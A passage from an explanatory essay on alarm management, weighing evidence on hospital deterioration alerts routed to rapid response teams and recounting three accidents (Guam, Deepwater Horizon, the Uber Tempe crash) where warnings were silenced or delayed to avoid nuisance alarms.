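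Most studies of alarm reduction do not test whether people respond better when there are fewer alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviews nine studies, which rarely measured what happened to patients. Many compared a unit only with its own past. In one, the total number of alarms rose after staff set individual limits. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which alarm management programmes had only a small overall effect on how often alarms occurred. A programme that barely reduces alarms cannot show whether having fewer of them improves attention.

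Training may improve the response directly. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses received a manual on alarms. Effective responses, in which the nurse interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9% of alarms. The study compared periods before and after the manual, so other changes may have contributed to the rise. More than half of alarms still got an ineffective response, such as being silenced without a check.

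### Sending the alarm to someone who can act

A hospital can also change who receives the alarm. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, did this with the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from the maker of the Epic Sepsis Model. The score uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and the system recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60 out of 100, the hospital's rapid response team, which is trained in critical care, receives a notification on a mobile device.

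Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas chose during a pilot to alert rapid response teams directly rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor, and that it also adjusted the alerts because they were oversensitive. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the system holds back an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

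Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues evaluated the system in a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Staff called the rapid response team in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3% (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

In the raw figures, the odds of death fell by 24%. After adjustment for the patients' risk, they fell by 18%, so part of the raw improvement came from patients who were less ill to begin with. For a group with a 23.1% risk of death, an 18% fall in the odds would reduce the risk to about 19.8%, a drop of 3.3 percentage points instead of the 4.5 in the raw figures.

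Even the adjusted figure may not be an effect of the alerts. The study compared patients before and after the change, so any other improvement in care over the same years would look like an effect of the alerts. The score also determined which patients counted as high-risk. If training led nurses to record vital signs more often, they could have caught brief peaks in the scores of healthier patients. Adding those patients to the high-risk group would lower its death rate without preventing any deaths.

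The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Calls to the rapid response team rose by 12.2 percentage points, and adjusted mortality fell by about 3.3 points. If the extra calls accounted for the whole improvement, roughly one in four of them would have saved a life. That is a lot to expect from a bedside visit, though some of the benefit could have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had a call anyway. Nahass and colleagues credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the patient record and notifications to the team. The study had no comparison group in which alerts based on the same score went to a different recipient, so it cannot isolate the effect of routing.

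Nevertheless, the score behind these results is not especially good, which fits the fifth view. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores on the same patients at seven hospitals. The Epic index had a C-statistic of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a simple public score that nurses can add up by hand and 0.89 for the best commercial score. If the deaths in New Jersey fell because of the system, a mediocre score was enough once a capable team received the alerts, though a better score might have reduced deaths further with the same team.

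*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* tests the same index with a design that gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. It compares patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group set off alerts, which prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. The alerts reduced escalations in care by about 10 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 20 points. This result applies only to patients near the threshold on four units of one hospital.

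The two studies also measure success in opposite ways. The threshold study counted calls to the rapid response team as escalations, along with transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, so fewer calls counted as a benefit. In New Jersey, more calls were a sign that the system was working. The number of calls alone therefore cannot show whether patients are better off.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, described in NEJM Journal Watch. A program looked for signs that nurses were concerned in how they kept records, such as vital signs taken at unusual times. Mortality was 0.55% in units with the program and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. The warning did not interrupt anyone. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* explains that it was built into the patient's chart, where staff could click for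 more detail. A warning can evidently help without sounding an alarm, but the trial did not compare this display with one that interrupts staff.

Kollef and colleagues (2014) tested routing more directly in a smaller study, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*. The system generated alerts for 571 patients, but the hospital's rapid response team received them for only half of those patients. Mortality was 7.3% with the alerts and 7.7% without, and transfers to intensive care were almost equal, though patients in the alert group went home about a day earlier. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. An 18% fall in the odds of death, as in New Jersey, would have cut mortality from 7.7% to about 6.4%, which is well within the trial's margin of error of about four percentage points.

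Other results are just as mixed. Monash Health (2023), an Australian hospital network, summarises a study in which automated pages about early deterioration led to more emergency calls, but mortality fell only in a unit with older patients who had several illnesses. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* includes 12 studies that measured mortality. Five found better survival and seven found no significant change. The steps between alarm and action may explain why some systems save lives and others do not, but no trial has yet compared different steps for the same alarm.

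### Three accidents with silenced warnings

Cutting nuisance alarms can also remove a warning that matters. Official investigators have examined three fatal accidents in which someone had silenced or delayed a warning to avoid nuisance alarms. Like the two shuttle losses, these cases are known because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often the practice does harm.

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. A radar system on the ground should have warned air traffic controllers that the aircraft was too low. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had inhibited the system within 54 nautical miles of the radar because of nuisance alarms, so it worked only in a one-mile-wide ring at the edge of its range. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an uninhibited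 system would have warned the controller about a minute before impact, early enough to alert the crew. It named the inhibition and the FAA's poor management of the system as a contributing factor, but gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it. The FAA had noted the inhibition in a 1995 evaluation and left it in place, so recording a change to an alarm is no protection unless someone reviews the change.

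On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. The rig's general alarm could sound automatically when detectors found gas or fire. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified that it was set to "inhibited", so the detectors alerted the bridge, but someone there had to sound the general alarm by hand. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, defended manual control as normal practice. The US Coast Guard's investigation listed bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. The presidential commission on the spill traced the blowout itself to cement that failed to seal the well and to a pressure test that the crew and BP's managers misread. An automatic alarm could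 not have prevented the blowout, though it could have given people a little more time to get away.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Like an on-delay on an industrial alarm, it also postponed the response to a real danger, and it took one of the last 1.2 seconds. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

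The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their overreliance on the automation. It did not name the delay as the cause. At about 43 miles an hour, the car needed about 26 metres to stop at the software's braking limit, and it had about 22 metres left when it detected the danger. Immediate full braking would not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to less than 20. Even without the delay, the software would not have braked that hard, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only when that could prevent a collision altogether. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable collision less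 severe.
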